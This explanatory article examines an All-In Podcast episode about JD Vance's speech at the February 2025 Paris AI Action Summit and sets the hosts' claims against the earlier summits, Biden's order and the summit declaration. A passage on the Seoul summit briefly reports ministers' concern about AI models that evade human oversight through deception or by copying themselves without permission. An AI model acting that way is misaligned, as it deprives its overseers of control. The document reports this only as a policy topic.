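# The All-In Podcast on the Paris AI Action Summit and JD Vance's Speech, February 2025

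## The summit, the speech and the people on the podcast

The All-In Podcast's *JD Vance's AI Speech, Techno-Optimists vs Doomers, Tariffs, AI Court Cases* is a 110-minute episode of an American talk show on business, technology and politics, dated 15 February 2025. Its longest part concerns a speech that US Vice President JD Vance gave four days earlier at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and technology companies about artificial intelligence (AI). The guest was the investor Naval Ravikant. David Sacks, a regular host who was then also President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, joined only for this segment. It runs from 23:20 to 1:11:06 in the show's chapter list. The others spent the rest of the episode on parenting, tariffs, a copyright ruling and sleep.

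### The hosts and their guest

The show has four hosts. Jason Calacanis, a startup investor, moderates. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, calls him the group's political outlier, who often criticizes Trump over Iran and inflation but shares the others' view of AI as a revolutionary technology. Chamath Palihapitiya is a venture capitalist who grew up in Canada in a Sri Lankan family, and a prominent Trump supporter. David Friedberg runs a company that breeds crops, including potatoes and strawberries. Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal and later chief executive of the software company Zenefits, and he co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures in 2017.

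Ravikant founded AngelList, which began as an email list matching start-ups with investors, and invested early in Twitter and Uber. He was building a hardware product at the time of the recording. All five speakers had made money by starting or funding technology companies, which is relevant when they agree about regulation.

### Sacks as host and official

President-elect Trump named Sacks "AI and Crypto Czar" on 5 December 2024. "Czar" is Washington slang for an official who coordinates one subject across the government; the formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. The job was never full-time, as Nover noted in *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar* when Trump announced it. Sacks held it as a special government employee, a category for outside experts who may work up to 130 days in any twelve months while keeping their private jobs.

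Sacks and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings after his appointment, at least $85 million of it Sacks's own, according to a government ethics memo that Weiss (2025) reported. They kept other investments. In a September 2025 letter, the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), a Democrat and an opponent of the administration, objected that the White House had waived ethics restrictions so that Sacks could keep stakes in the industries he oversaw. Her office also asked how many days he had worked, but the letter does not establish that he worked more than he was allowed to.

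Sacks left the post in March 2026. On 26 March he told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended, Bose reported for Reuters. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an administration official confirmed the exit, and adds that the 130 days did not run consecutively, which is how they could be spread over fourteen months. Sacks then became co-chair, with Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts on which Friedberg also sits.

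Sacks kept his influence after losing the title. In September 2026 Basu described him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president, and listed Palihapitiya among the people being mentioned for a new AI czar job. Duster (2026) reported on 4 October, in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, that the job went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

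In February 2025, listeners heard Sacks, a serving official, explain his own government's policy to his friends on a show he co-hosted. His co-hosts treated this partly as a joke and partly as a constraint. When Sacks left the recording, Calacanis said he wished they could talk about Ukraine, "but we're not allowed." Sacks acted as both official and co-host again that July, when he and his co-hosts took the stage in Washington to present the administration's AI Action Plan. Fortune (2025) lists Vance among the guests they interviewed there.

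### Three summits, an executive order and a Chinese model

The Paris meeting was the third in a series. The British government held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its purpose was to get governments, including those of the US and China, to discuss severe risks from the most advanced AI systems. "AI safety" here means work and policy to prevent serious harm from AI, whether through misuse or loss of human control. South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, where leaders met by video and ministers met in person. That summit continued the Bletchley agenda of shared study, testing by public institutes and commitments by companies, and added innovation and inclusion.

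France hosted the third AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. President Emmanuel Macron's government dropped "safety" from the title and widened the subject to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, describe a three-way split at the summit among a hands-off United States, a Europe tightening its rules, and a China expanding AI through state-backed companies. Macron announced new investments and pitched Europe as a "third way". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, defended the EU's rules but also promised to cut red tape. More than 60 countries signed a closing declaration, but the US did not.

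Two events of the previous month stand behind the conversation on the podcast, and the speakers mention both without much explanation.

On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in written steps before answering. R1 scored about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, a comparable model from the American company OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek made its model open by publishing the weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and put the computing cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. The US had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and many investors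 had assumed that America had a comfortable lead in AI. On 27 January, the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

Trump signed his executive order on AI, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 23 January. On his first day in office he had already cancelled President Joe Biden's order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. The new order directed officials to find and undo measures taken under Biden's, and declared it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also gave a small group of officials, including Sacks as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, 180 days to write an action plan. In the AI segment, Sacks traces Vance's language about dominance to this order and says the speech elaborated on official policy.

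### What Vance said in Paris

In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) spoke for fifteen and a half minutes in his first major policy speech as vice president. After thanking Macron for dinner and Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, for co-hosting, he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, which had given an earlier summit its title. By opportunity he meant uses of AI in the economy, job creation, national security, health care and free expression. He said that conferences on new technology tend to be "too risk averse", and that he had never encountered a technology that so clearly required the opposite.

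He then set out four points:

- American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the US would be the partner of choice for other countries and for businesses.
- Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", so the administration would favour growth.
- AI had to stay free from ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship.
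- The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path" so that it created jobs in the United States.

Calacanis read this list out on the podcast almost as Vance gave it, but left out the offer of partnership in the first point and the censorship clause in the third.

On the first point, Vance said that the US had every component of the AI "stack", from chip design to applications, and promised that the most powerful systems would be built there with chips that Americans had both designed and manufactured. The manufacturing was an ambition, since factories in Taiwan then made nearly all of the leading AI chips. He said he wanted partners, but that partnership needed an international system of rules that fosters AI "rather than strangles it", and he asked Europeans to look at the technology with optimism. He credited America's position to its open regulatory environment and cited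 an estimate that worldwide AI spending would reach about $700 billion in 2028, with more than half of it in the US. He also said that the executive order would lead to an action plan that avoided "an overly precautionary regulatory regime", and invited other countries to follow the model if it suited them.

Vance's tone hardened when he turned to European law. He said some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He criticised two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act against illegal content, and the largest of them to assess and reduce wider risks, including disinformation. Vance accepted protecting children from online predators but objected to preventing adults from seeing opinions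 that a government considers misinformation. He said the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, imposes endless compliance costs on small firms and has led some to block European users altogether. Neither law is specifically about AI. Vance did not name the EU's AI Act, whose first prohibitions had begun to apply on 2 February, nine days before the speech.

Vance then moved from regulation to energy. He argued that AI needs reliable electricity and good chips, and that too many friendly countries were losing their industry while driving dependable power off their grids. He said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about ..." but by power plants and chip factories. He compared the moment to the invention of the steam engine and of Bessemer steel, and said this new industrial revolution would not arrive if overregulation kept innovators from taking risks.

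Vance then said that firms with an existing market advantage were very often the ones demanding the strictest regulation. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he argued, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Sacks took up this warning on the podcast, calling the problem regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules for their own benefit. Vance gave no example of such a company or rule, but he did give examples of ideological bias, recalling image generators that had shown George Washington as black and America's First World War soldiers as women. Google had stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people in February 2024 after complaints about similar historical images.

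The speech was most severe on foreign adversaries. Vance said authoritarian regimes had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and had stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence. He said the administration would block such efforts, protect American chips and AI from theft, and work with allies to close off adversaries' routes to dangerous capabilities. He also warned the governments in the room against buying cheap, subsidised equipment, such as surveillance cameras and 5G networks, because such deals meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Most listeners probably understood him to mean China, whose vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, was attending the summit, but he did not name the country, as Sacks correctly recalled on the podcast. Later policy complicated the promise about chips. Bose notes that Sacks, as czar, presided over a loosening of Biden-era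 limits on AI chip shipments to China.

Vance promised that the administration would "always center American workers" in its AI policy. He said near the start that AI would "never replace human beings", and later argued that its most immediate uses, in law, medicine and manufacturing, would almost all supplement people's work. He expected higher productivity to bring higher wages and better benefits. He said schools would teach students to manage and supervise AI tools, and workers would have "a seat at the table" in every major federal decision. He also said a workforce trained in AI and a "worker first approach" to immigration would bring back businesses that had moved jobs abroad. These were statements of intent, and the speech contained no programme for anyone who did lose a job.

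Vance closed by describing how, the day before, his hosts had let him hold a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. It had made him think of weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. He said that holding back on AI would endanger the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. Half a minute before the end, he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters" and now had to be on opportunity.

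Vance mentioned AI safety four times in the speech and conceded something to it only in this last mention. He did not say which concerns he would keep. In a post on X soon afterwards, which Calacanis read out in the AI segment, he named one, consumer fraud, and called it "a valid reason to worry about safety". The caveat should count against the reading that Vance dismissed safety outright, but it is weak, and he emphasised other things when he described the speech a month later. He told a technology conference that his message in Paris had been to embrace the future "head-on" and not to be afraid of AI.

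### Who wrote the speech

Calacanis opened the podcast's AI segment by suggesting that Sacks had a hand in Vance's speech. He said it contained many ideas "that maybe we've all talked about" and asked Sacks how it had come together and how proud he was. When Sacks asked what he was implying, Calacanis replied, "I'm implying you might have workshopped it with him." He then said that perhaps Vance was simply smart, and settled on both explanations. Sacks said that the vice president "wrote the speech or at least directed all of it", that the ideas were Vance's, and that he himself would take no credit.

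Sacks denied writing the speech, and nobody pressed him further. His phrase "at least directed" allows for the possibility that other people helped draft it, and he did not say whether he had seen or commented on a text beforehand. The overlap of ideas that Calacanis noticed is weak evidence either way, because Vance had been a venture capitalist before entering politics and could have formed the same opinions in the same circles. Later in the segment, Sacks gave his own view that AI will arrive whatever anyone does. He said he did not want to ascribe this view to the vice president, though he thought he could hear a hint of it in the speech.

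## The hosts' account of a break with AI safety

To explain Vance's opening line, Sacks said that recent summits had been "exclusively focused on AI safety", including the last one held in person, at Bletchley Park. He described European regulation as "completely preoccupied with safety" and Biden's executive order as "based around safety", and said that press coverage dwelt on the risks and regulators "never talk about the opportunities". Sacks called Vance's announcement that he had come to discuss AI opportunity "a breath of fresh air" and "kind of a shot across the bow", and joked that some European officials had needed their fainting couches.

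Nobody else on the recording questioned this history. Sacks is mostly right about what governments did at the earlier summits but misdescribes what they said there. He also leaves out that France had changed the summit's focus months before Vance arrived.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Four of Britain's five objectives for Bletchley concerned the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and ways to reduce those risks. The fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several governments and companies agreed that states would help test new models before release, and the countries present backed a scientific report on AI risk led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some participants wanted to go further and require developers to prove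 that a model was safe before deploying it. Benefits received less attention, though the roughly 150 delegates discussed health care, education and climate change, and Britain and its partners announced an £80 million programme to support AI work in Africa.

The text that 28 countries and the EU endorsed there is more hopeful than Sacks suggests. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and its promise for public services, food security, science and clean energy. The signatories asked for regulation that was "pro-innovation and proportionate". They also warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or unintentionally, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. But the two tasks they listed for their joint work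 were both about risk. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and make national policies to deal with them.

Sacks left out the Seoul summit. His remark about the last in-person event is true of heads of government, who joined the Seoul meeting by video, but not of their ministers, who met in person, according to China Daily. The agenda also counts against him, because the ministers discussed safety, sustainability and resilience. The heads of government met on a separate day to discuss innovation, inclusivity and the promises made at Bletchley, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*.

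Leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A longer statement by ministers has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The innovation paragraphs cover help for start-ups and small firms, AI in manufacturing and logistics, and retraining for workers. The ministers were more specific about safety, describing models that could help someone make biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission.

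The practical results of Seoul were also mainly about safety. Governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, and 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks unmanageable. This may be why other commentators have used language similar to Sacks's "exclusively". Laura Caroli, in *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, wrote of an "exclusive focus on safety" before Paris. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, wrote that Seoul had emphasised safety to the near exclusion of other concerns. Both descriptions are more accurate about the summits' practical work than about their declarations.

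### Biden's order and European law

Biden's order was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and its most direct demand on AI companies was about safety. Section 4 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing very powerful models. Until officials set a better threshold, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to describe how they protected the model from theft and hand over the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws.

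But Biden began the order with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", and only one of its eight principles was mainly about whether AI systems are safe and secure. Others covered innovation, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. The fifth section, on innovation and competition, told officials to:

- speed up visas for foreign AI experts;
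- start a pilot scheme giving researchers access to computing power and data;
- fund at least four new national AI research institutes, on top of 25;
- help train 500 new researchers by 2025;
- use their powers to stop dominant firms from disadvantaging smaller ones.

Parts of Biden's order are close to what Vance said in Paris. Biden wrote that workers needed "a seat at the table", the phrase Vance used, though Biden added that this included collective bargaining. Biden also promised safeguards against fraud, the one AI risk that Vance singled out on X after the speech. Sacks could fairly say that the order put safety first, but it is not a fair example of officials never discussing opportunities.

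Sacks has a better case on European law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assess and reduce the risks before putting them on the market. That matches his complaint that Europe tries "to regulate away safety risks before they happen". But the Act also lists support for innovation among its purposes and provides for "sandboxes" in which firms can try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. Caroli says the EU's approach is based on fundamental rights and trustworthiness as well as safety. Sacks uses "safety" for all of these, so the term covers both the EU's concern about biased hiring tools and the concern about engineered viruses at the Bletchley summit.

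His claim that regulators "never" mention opportunities is false. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted Bletchley, called AI "a hugely exciting technology" during the Seoul summit and said that "to get the upside we must ensure it's safe". But Sacks was right to notice a real change of argument. Sunak and Biden treated the benefits of AI as a reason to work on safety, whereas Vance treated them as a reason to spend less time on it.

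### France had already changed the subject

The British chair's summary of November 2023 referred to forthcoming "AI Safety Summits" in South Korea and France. By 21 May 2024, more than five months before Trump won the election, the leaders meeting in Seoul were calling the French event the "AI Action Summit".

Working groups for Paris had been meeting since the summer of 2024. On 22 January 2025, nearly three weeks before Vance spoke, the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) announced five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Its three objectives were wide access to safe and reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance. Safety had been the purpose of the summit, but the organisers now placed it mainly within the "trust in AI" theme. The law firm Akin Gump's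 *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* gives that theme's aim as building trust on "an objective scientific consensus on safety and security issues".

Caroli writes that Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity rather than risk management, and that he made the event far larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. France received investment pledges of more than €109 billion. Caroli thinks the Trump administration "clearly agrees" with Macron's move away from rights and risks. The NPR host Leila Fadel said the summit series was "becoming less and less about safety" when she introduced Shivaram (2025), *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*. Tech Brew's *Lighter regulation was in vogue at the Paris AI Summit* reported that Macron, too, had called for lighter rules.

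Vance himself told the audience that he appreciated the "deregulatory flavor" of many conversations at the conference, a remark that Sacks did not mention. The summit's organizers had already chosen AI opportunity, the subject of his opening line. He added an explicit contrast with safety and, above all, a warning to Europe about its treatment of American technology companies. The phrase "shot across the bow" describes that warning well. Von der Leyen spoke next, after Vance had left, and also talked about optimism and investment, saying that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". The quarrel in Paris was more about who would set the terms than about whether to discuss opportunity. France's approach included environmental limits and shared global governance, while Vance's rested on American leadership.

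### A new topic, a new policy or a denial of risk

A turn away from AI safety can mean that governments started talking about other things, that they changed their policy, or that they stopped believing the risks were serious. Any of these can happen without the others. A government can talk about growth at a summit while it continues to test models at home, or drop a rule because it works badly while still fearing the danger it was meant to reduce.

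Vance's speech changed the topic. It also supported a change of policy, since Vance promised an action plan without heavy precautions, but that change had started in Washington with Trump's January order. The order assigned Sacks and two other officials to lead the review of everything done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025), so Sacks was praising a change that he was responsible for carrying out.

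Vance's speech is weaker evidence than his post on X that he denied the risks of AI. He included a short caveat about safety near the end of the speech, and he warned about stolen technology and authoritarian governments, which implies that AI can do harm in the wrong hands. In the post, he wrote that the risks of AI were either "overstated" or "difficult to avoid", and that it would be "much worse" if a peer nation were six months ahead of the US. Only "overstated" plays down the size of the risks, since a danger that is difficult to avoid may still be grave.

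Sacks argued for changing both the topic of discussion and the policy. He acknowledged the risks ("It's true. There are risks") but complained that officials discussed nothing else. When he later dismissed "doomerism", he was answering Calacanis's prediction that AI would destroy millions of jobs. The remark does not show his opinion on bioweapons or loss of control, which he did not discuss in the segment.

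Ravikant came closest to denying the danger. He said he was "not an AI doomer" and did not think AI would end the world. He compared the fear to a religion that keeps finding new causes for the end of humanity, such as climate change, an asteroid, COVID-19 or AI, and he thought leading AI companies had their own reasons to believe in it. This may explain why such fears spread, but it does not show that any particular one is wrong. He was also rejecting a stronger claim than governments had made. The Bletchley signatories warned of catastrophe, which can fall well short of the end of the world, as COVID-19 did when it killed millions of people.

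Ravikant was also afraid of what the few people who would control AI might do to everyone else in the name of helping them. He worried that the cost of training large models would concentrate control in a few companies, and he was uneasy about OpenAI's plan to move away from its nonprofit form. Most people would consider such concentration of control a serious risk, but the Bletchley governments had put other risks at the centre of their work.

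### Friedberg's optimists and pessimists

Friedberg attributed the disagreement between countries to a divide between techno-optimists and techno-pessimists. Optimists believe faster progress in AI, automation, bioengineering and energy will make goods cheaper and give everyone more. Pessimists worry about what they might lose, such as jobs. He argued that people who already have a lot fear the downside more than they want the upside, so the EU and "large parts" of the United States are cautious while China and India are eager.

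Friedberg's evidence was GDP per person: $60,000 a year in the EU, about $82,000 in the US, $12,600 in China and $2,500 in India. The last three match World Bank figures for 2023 at market exchange rates, but the EU's figure on that basis was only about $41,000. His $60,000 is close to the EU's figure at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices. By that measure, China had about $24,500 and India about $10,000. Mixing the two measures makes the average EU resident look nearly five times as rich as the average Chinese resident, when the real ratio was a little over three at market rates and about two and a half after adjusting for prices. The error exaggerates his point but doesn't overturn it, because the four rank in the same order on either measure.

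The argument has larger problems. Income cannot explain why the US, the richest of the four, was deregulating while the poorer EU was bringing in new rules. China and India both signed the Bletchley warning, and by February 2025 both had set up national bodies for AI safety, though *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* (Wildeford, 2025) points out that these were mostly combinations of existing institutions. Friedberg's account also fits some fears better than others. A wealthy country may well have more to lose from disruption to comfortable jobs, but it is harder to see why a poor country should care less about a cyberattack or an epidemic.

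When Calacanis asked which camp he belonged to, Friedberg said he had no techno-pessimism at all and was only trying to explain the other side. He thought pessimists wrongly imagined a new technology in an otherwise unchanged world. Nobody foresaw that mass car ownership would create work for mechanics, dealers and road builders, and he expected AI to make possible projects as strange as cities in the ocean. He predicted that countries that embraced technology would become more capitalist and need less government, while in hesitant countries the government would end up running the economy. On this view, China's economy would keep growing and Europe's would stagnate. China fits his prediction poorly, because the state already directs much of its economy.

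### How others read the speech

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave the harshest reading in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. Mowshowitz believes that machines more capable than people could kill everyone, and had seen the earlier summits as perhaps the most promising route to international cooperation to prevent this. He called the summit "anti-safety" because he thought the French and the Americans had done more than neglect safety. He accused France of using the event to raise money and promote its AI company, Mistral, and accused Vance of opposing any precaution. He also objected to Vance's statement that AI would "never replace human beings", which he considered an article of faith, since AI was already replacing some translators.

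The label describes the mood among the leaders better than it describes everything that happened. The organisers left Bengio's finished report, the main scientific product of the Bletchley agenda, to side events. But several companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, had published safety frameworks by the time of the summit, as companies had promised in Seoul, and France had set up its own institute for evaluating AI. Mowshowitz also goes too far in claiming that Vance opposed all precautions, overlooking Vance's caveat and his promise to protect American AI and chips from theft.

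Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, gave these passages much more weight in *Emergency blog post*, which he wrote from the airport in Paris. He found the speech more encouraging than a leaked draft of the summit's statement because Vance had at least acknowledged that safety concerns were real. He thought Vance might accept light rules aimed only at the most extreme risks, provided that large companies did not write them. He inferred this because Vance had played down the other risks, which left only the extreme ones. He admitted that Vance had not said this outright, and Vance's post on X weakens the inference, since the concern Vance named there was consumer fraud. Brundage had better grounds for welcoming the remarks about theft. He expected security to win support from both parties, whereas "safety" had acquired a bad name.

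Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, agreed with much of what Vance said. He thought the US should lead in AI and work with other democracies, that Europe had regulated technology too heavily, and that optimism was better than fear. But he objected that optimism does not remove the risks, and he asked what plan Vance had for keeping AI from replacing workers. Brundage, who had helped build a team to study the question, wrote that no such plan existed. Wildeford blamed France for the change of topic and expected the mood to change again, because the consensus about AI had changed every year since 2022.

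The reading closest to Sacks's came from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington where Adam Thierer works on technology policy. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published on the day of the speech, described the tone of earlier summits as "pessimistic and foreboding" and Biden's approach as "fundamentally fear-based". It welcomed the change on strategic grounds, arguing that if Western governments weaken their own technology companies with precautionary rules, authoritarian states will fill the gap and both Europe and America will lose. That argument deserves an answer, even though the history behind it, like Sacks's, leaves out the hopeful half of Biden's order and of the Bletchley text.

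MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was also glad that AI safety had lost prominence, but for nearly the opposite reason. He considered human extinction a speculative worry that distracted governments from dangers they could already study, such as AI help with chemical and biological weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks. He therefore wanted the testing institutes to survive under whatever name, and praised the joint British and American tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release. He thought the lesson of Paris was "not an end to AI regulation" but better attention to these dangers. The distinction between real and speculative dangers is less clear than he suggests, because the governments at Bletchley and Seoul had put weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control on the same agenda, and the institutes he wanted to keep were the main result of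 that agenda.

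## The declaration that the US and UK did not sign, and what followed

Nobody in the AI segment mentioned the declaration that closed the Paris summit, or that the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Calacanis introduced the event as "the AI Action Summit, whatever that is", and the conversation stayed on Vance's speech. Sacks said that Vance wanted Europeans as partners, but didn't mention that the US had just declined to sign the summit's main joint text.

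The omission matters because the declaration's text bears on Sacks's claim that officials talked only about safety. Most of those officials signed the declaration that week, and safety was a small part of it.

### What the signatories agreed to

The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued by the French president's office on 11 February, has six paragraphs. The signatories set themselves six priorities:

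- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- innovation, without concentrating the market;
- good effects on work and labour markets;
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet";
- more international cooperation on governance.

Some of the declaration is close to what people said on the podcast. Ravikant feared that a few companies would control AI, and the signatories wanted to avoid market concentration and support open models. Vance had promised a "pro-worker" path, and the signatories wanted AI to improve working conditions.

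The practical steps were modest. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, founded a platform and incubator for "public interest" AI to share data, computing power and expertise. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

The declaration was not legally binding, so the US avoided no legal duty by refusing to sign. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that member states approved the text as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"). They finished voting on the evening of 6 February, five days before Vance spoke, so the text they approved was not a reply to him.

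In the declaration's one short paragraph on safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks "to information integrity", which roughly means misinformation. They named no other danger in that paragraph, and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control appear nowhere in the text. A footnote limits the declaration to civil uses of AI, but it describes this limit as the approach of the earlier summits, where governments had discussed all three dangers, so the limit doesn't explain their absence.

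Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that the text ignored the risks governments had agreed on at Bletchley. His institute urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS, and called the declaration extremely vague. Tegmark was right about the content, though the signatories acknowledged the earlier summits. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, similarly told the trade magazine Computer Weekly that the statement did not build on "the safety commitments of previous summits" and offered no tools for holding technology companies accountable.

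Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, thought critics were paying too much attention to the communiqué. He told the same magazine that the institutions and money announced in Paris, including the new public interest foundation Current AI, were far more important. Wildeford also welcomed Current AI, whose initial funding he put at $400 million, but called the declaration disappointing.

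### Counting the signatories

Reports give the number of signatories as 58, 60, 61 or more, partly because the first official list contained a mistake. The Élysée numbered the countries from 1 to 58 but listed Estonia twice, so it named only 57. The copy on the Prime Minister of Canada's website lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, making 58 countries. It also lists the European Union and the African Union Commission, which brings the total to 60.

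The best-supported count is 58 countries, which the Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also gave. CSIS counted 61 "countries and regional blocs", while Climate Action, an environmental business outlet, counted 61 countries plus the two blocs. Some countries may have signed later, but neither official list names any extra ones, so the common phrase "more than 60 countries" is probably a little high. The Élysée also listed organisations such as UNESCO, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face, and counting these can raise the total further.

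China, India and every EU member state signed the declaration, which fits poorly with Friedberg's division between cautious and eager countries. Six of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration did not sign. Besides the US and Britain, Wildeford names Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines.

### Why Britain refused

Britain at first gave only a general reason for not signing. Reuters quoted a spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, as saying that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". The government later explained that it felt the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

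On its face, this is a complaint that the text did too little about serious risk. But Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that it was unclear whether Britain objected to any particular passage or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". The fact-checking charity Full Fact said the refusal could damage Britain's credibility as a leader on safe AI.

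The two motives are compatible, and the public statements don't show whether Britain acted on one or both. But its next step, described below, was consistent with the reason it gave.

### Why the US refused

The US did not immediately give an official reason for not signing, Reuters reported. The closest thing to an official position is Vance's speech, in which he objected to ideological bias and to tighter rules on American companies.

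Accounts of the specific US objections come from press reports. According to CSIS, the US "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism and at the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These reported objections fit the administration's wider politics, which is why Tennison found the refusal unsurprising. The paragraph on safety may also have caused trouble, because the one risk it named was to "information integrity", and Vance had just told the same audience that governments use the word "misinformation" to suppress opinions. That is an inference from the two texts, and no American official is known to have given it as a reason.

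A country could refuse to sign and still support AI safety. Tegmark's institute wanted countries to refuse because the text was too weak on safety, and Wildeford was glad that the US and Britain had refused. Britain gave a similar reason. The reported American objections concerned other subjects, so they are no evidence that the US wanted stronger language on severe risks. Vance's post on X is much better evidence of his attitude to those risks than the missing signature.

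### New names for the testing institutes

On 14 February 2025, three days after the refusal, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud.

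The change was smaller than the new name suggested. The institute continued to test advanced models for dangerous abilities and to research loss of control, which many people would consider the core of AI safety. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced systems under human control. Frazier, Givens and colleagues (2025) had already asked in February, on the legal podcast *Lawfare Daily*, whether Paris marked a formal pivot from AI safety to AI security. In Britain it did, in that the government narrowed its focus to the most severe risks.

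The American institute kept its name until 3 June 2025, although CSIS had heard rumours of a change during the Paris summit. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said national security had been used as a pretext for regulation and censorship, and promised that they would no longer limit innovators.

CAISI nevertheless kept much of the old institute's technical work. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Lutnick also told it to examine foreign AI systems for security flaws and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American products. That autumn, CAISI published a study that found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack with malicious instructions than the American models it tested.

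MacCarthy had hoped in February that the testing institutes would survive under whatever name, and both did. Their survival is also some evidence that the two governments still believed in severe risks, since they would have little reason to pay people to measure risks they thought imaginary.

### The AI Action Plan and the All-In event

The administration published its promised AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 and presented it that day at the Washington event. The All-In podcast hosted the event with the Hill and Valley Forum, a group that brings together technology investors and politicians. Fortune credits the plan to Sacks and to Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

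An audience of several hundred stood and cheered when Vance came on stage. He told them that America had the best hardware and software but could not become complacent, and said, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders." Friedberg said from the stage that AI was "not destroying jobs" and blamed the media for a false narrative. He had been more cautious in February, when he said that the balance between lost and new jobs was unknown and that he was only betting the new ones would come faster.

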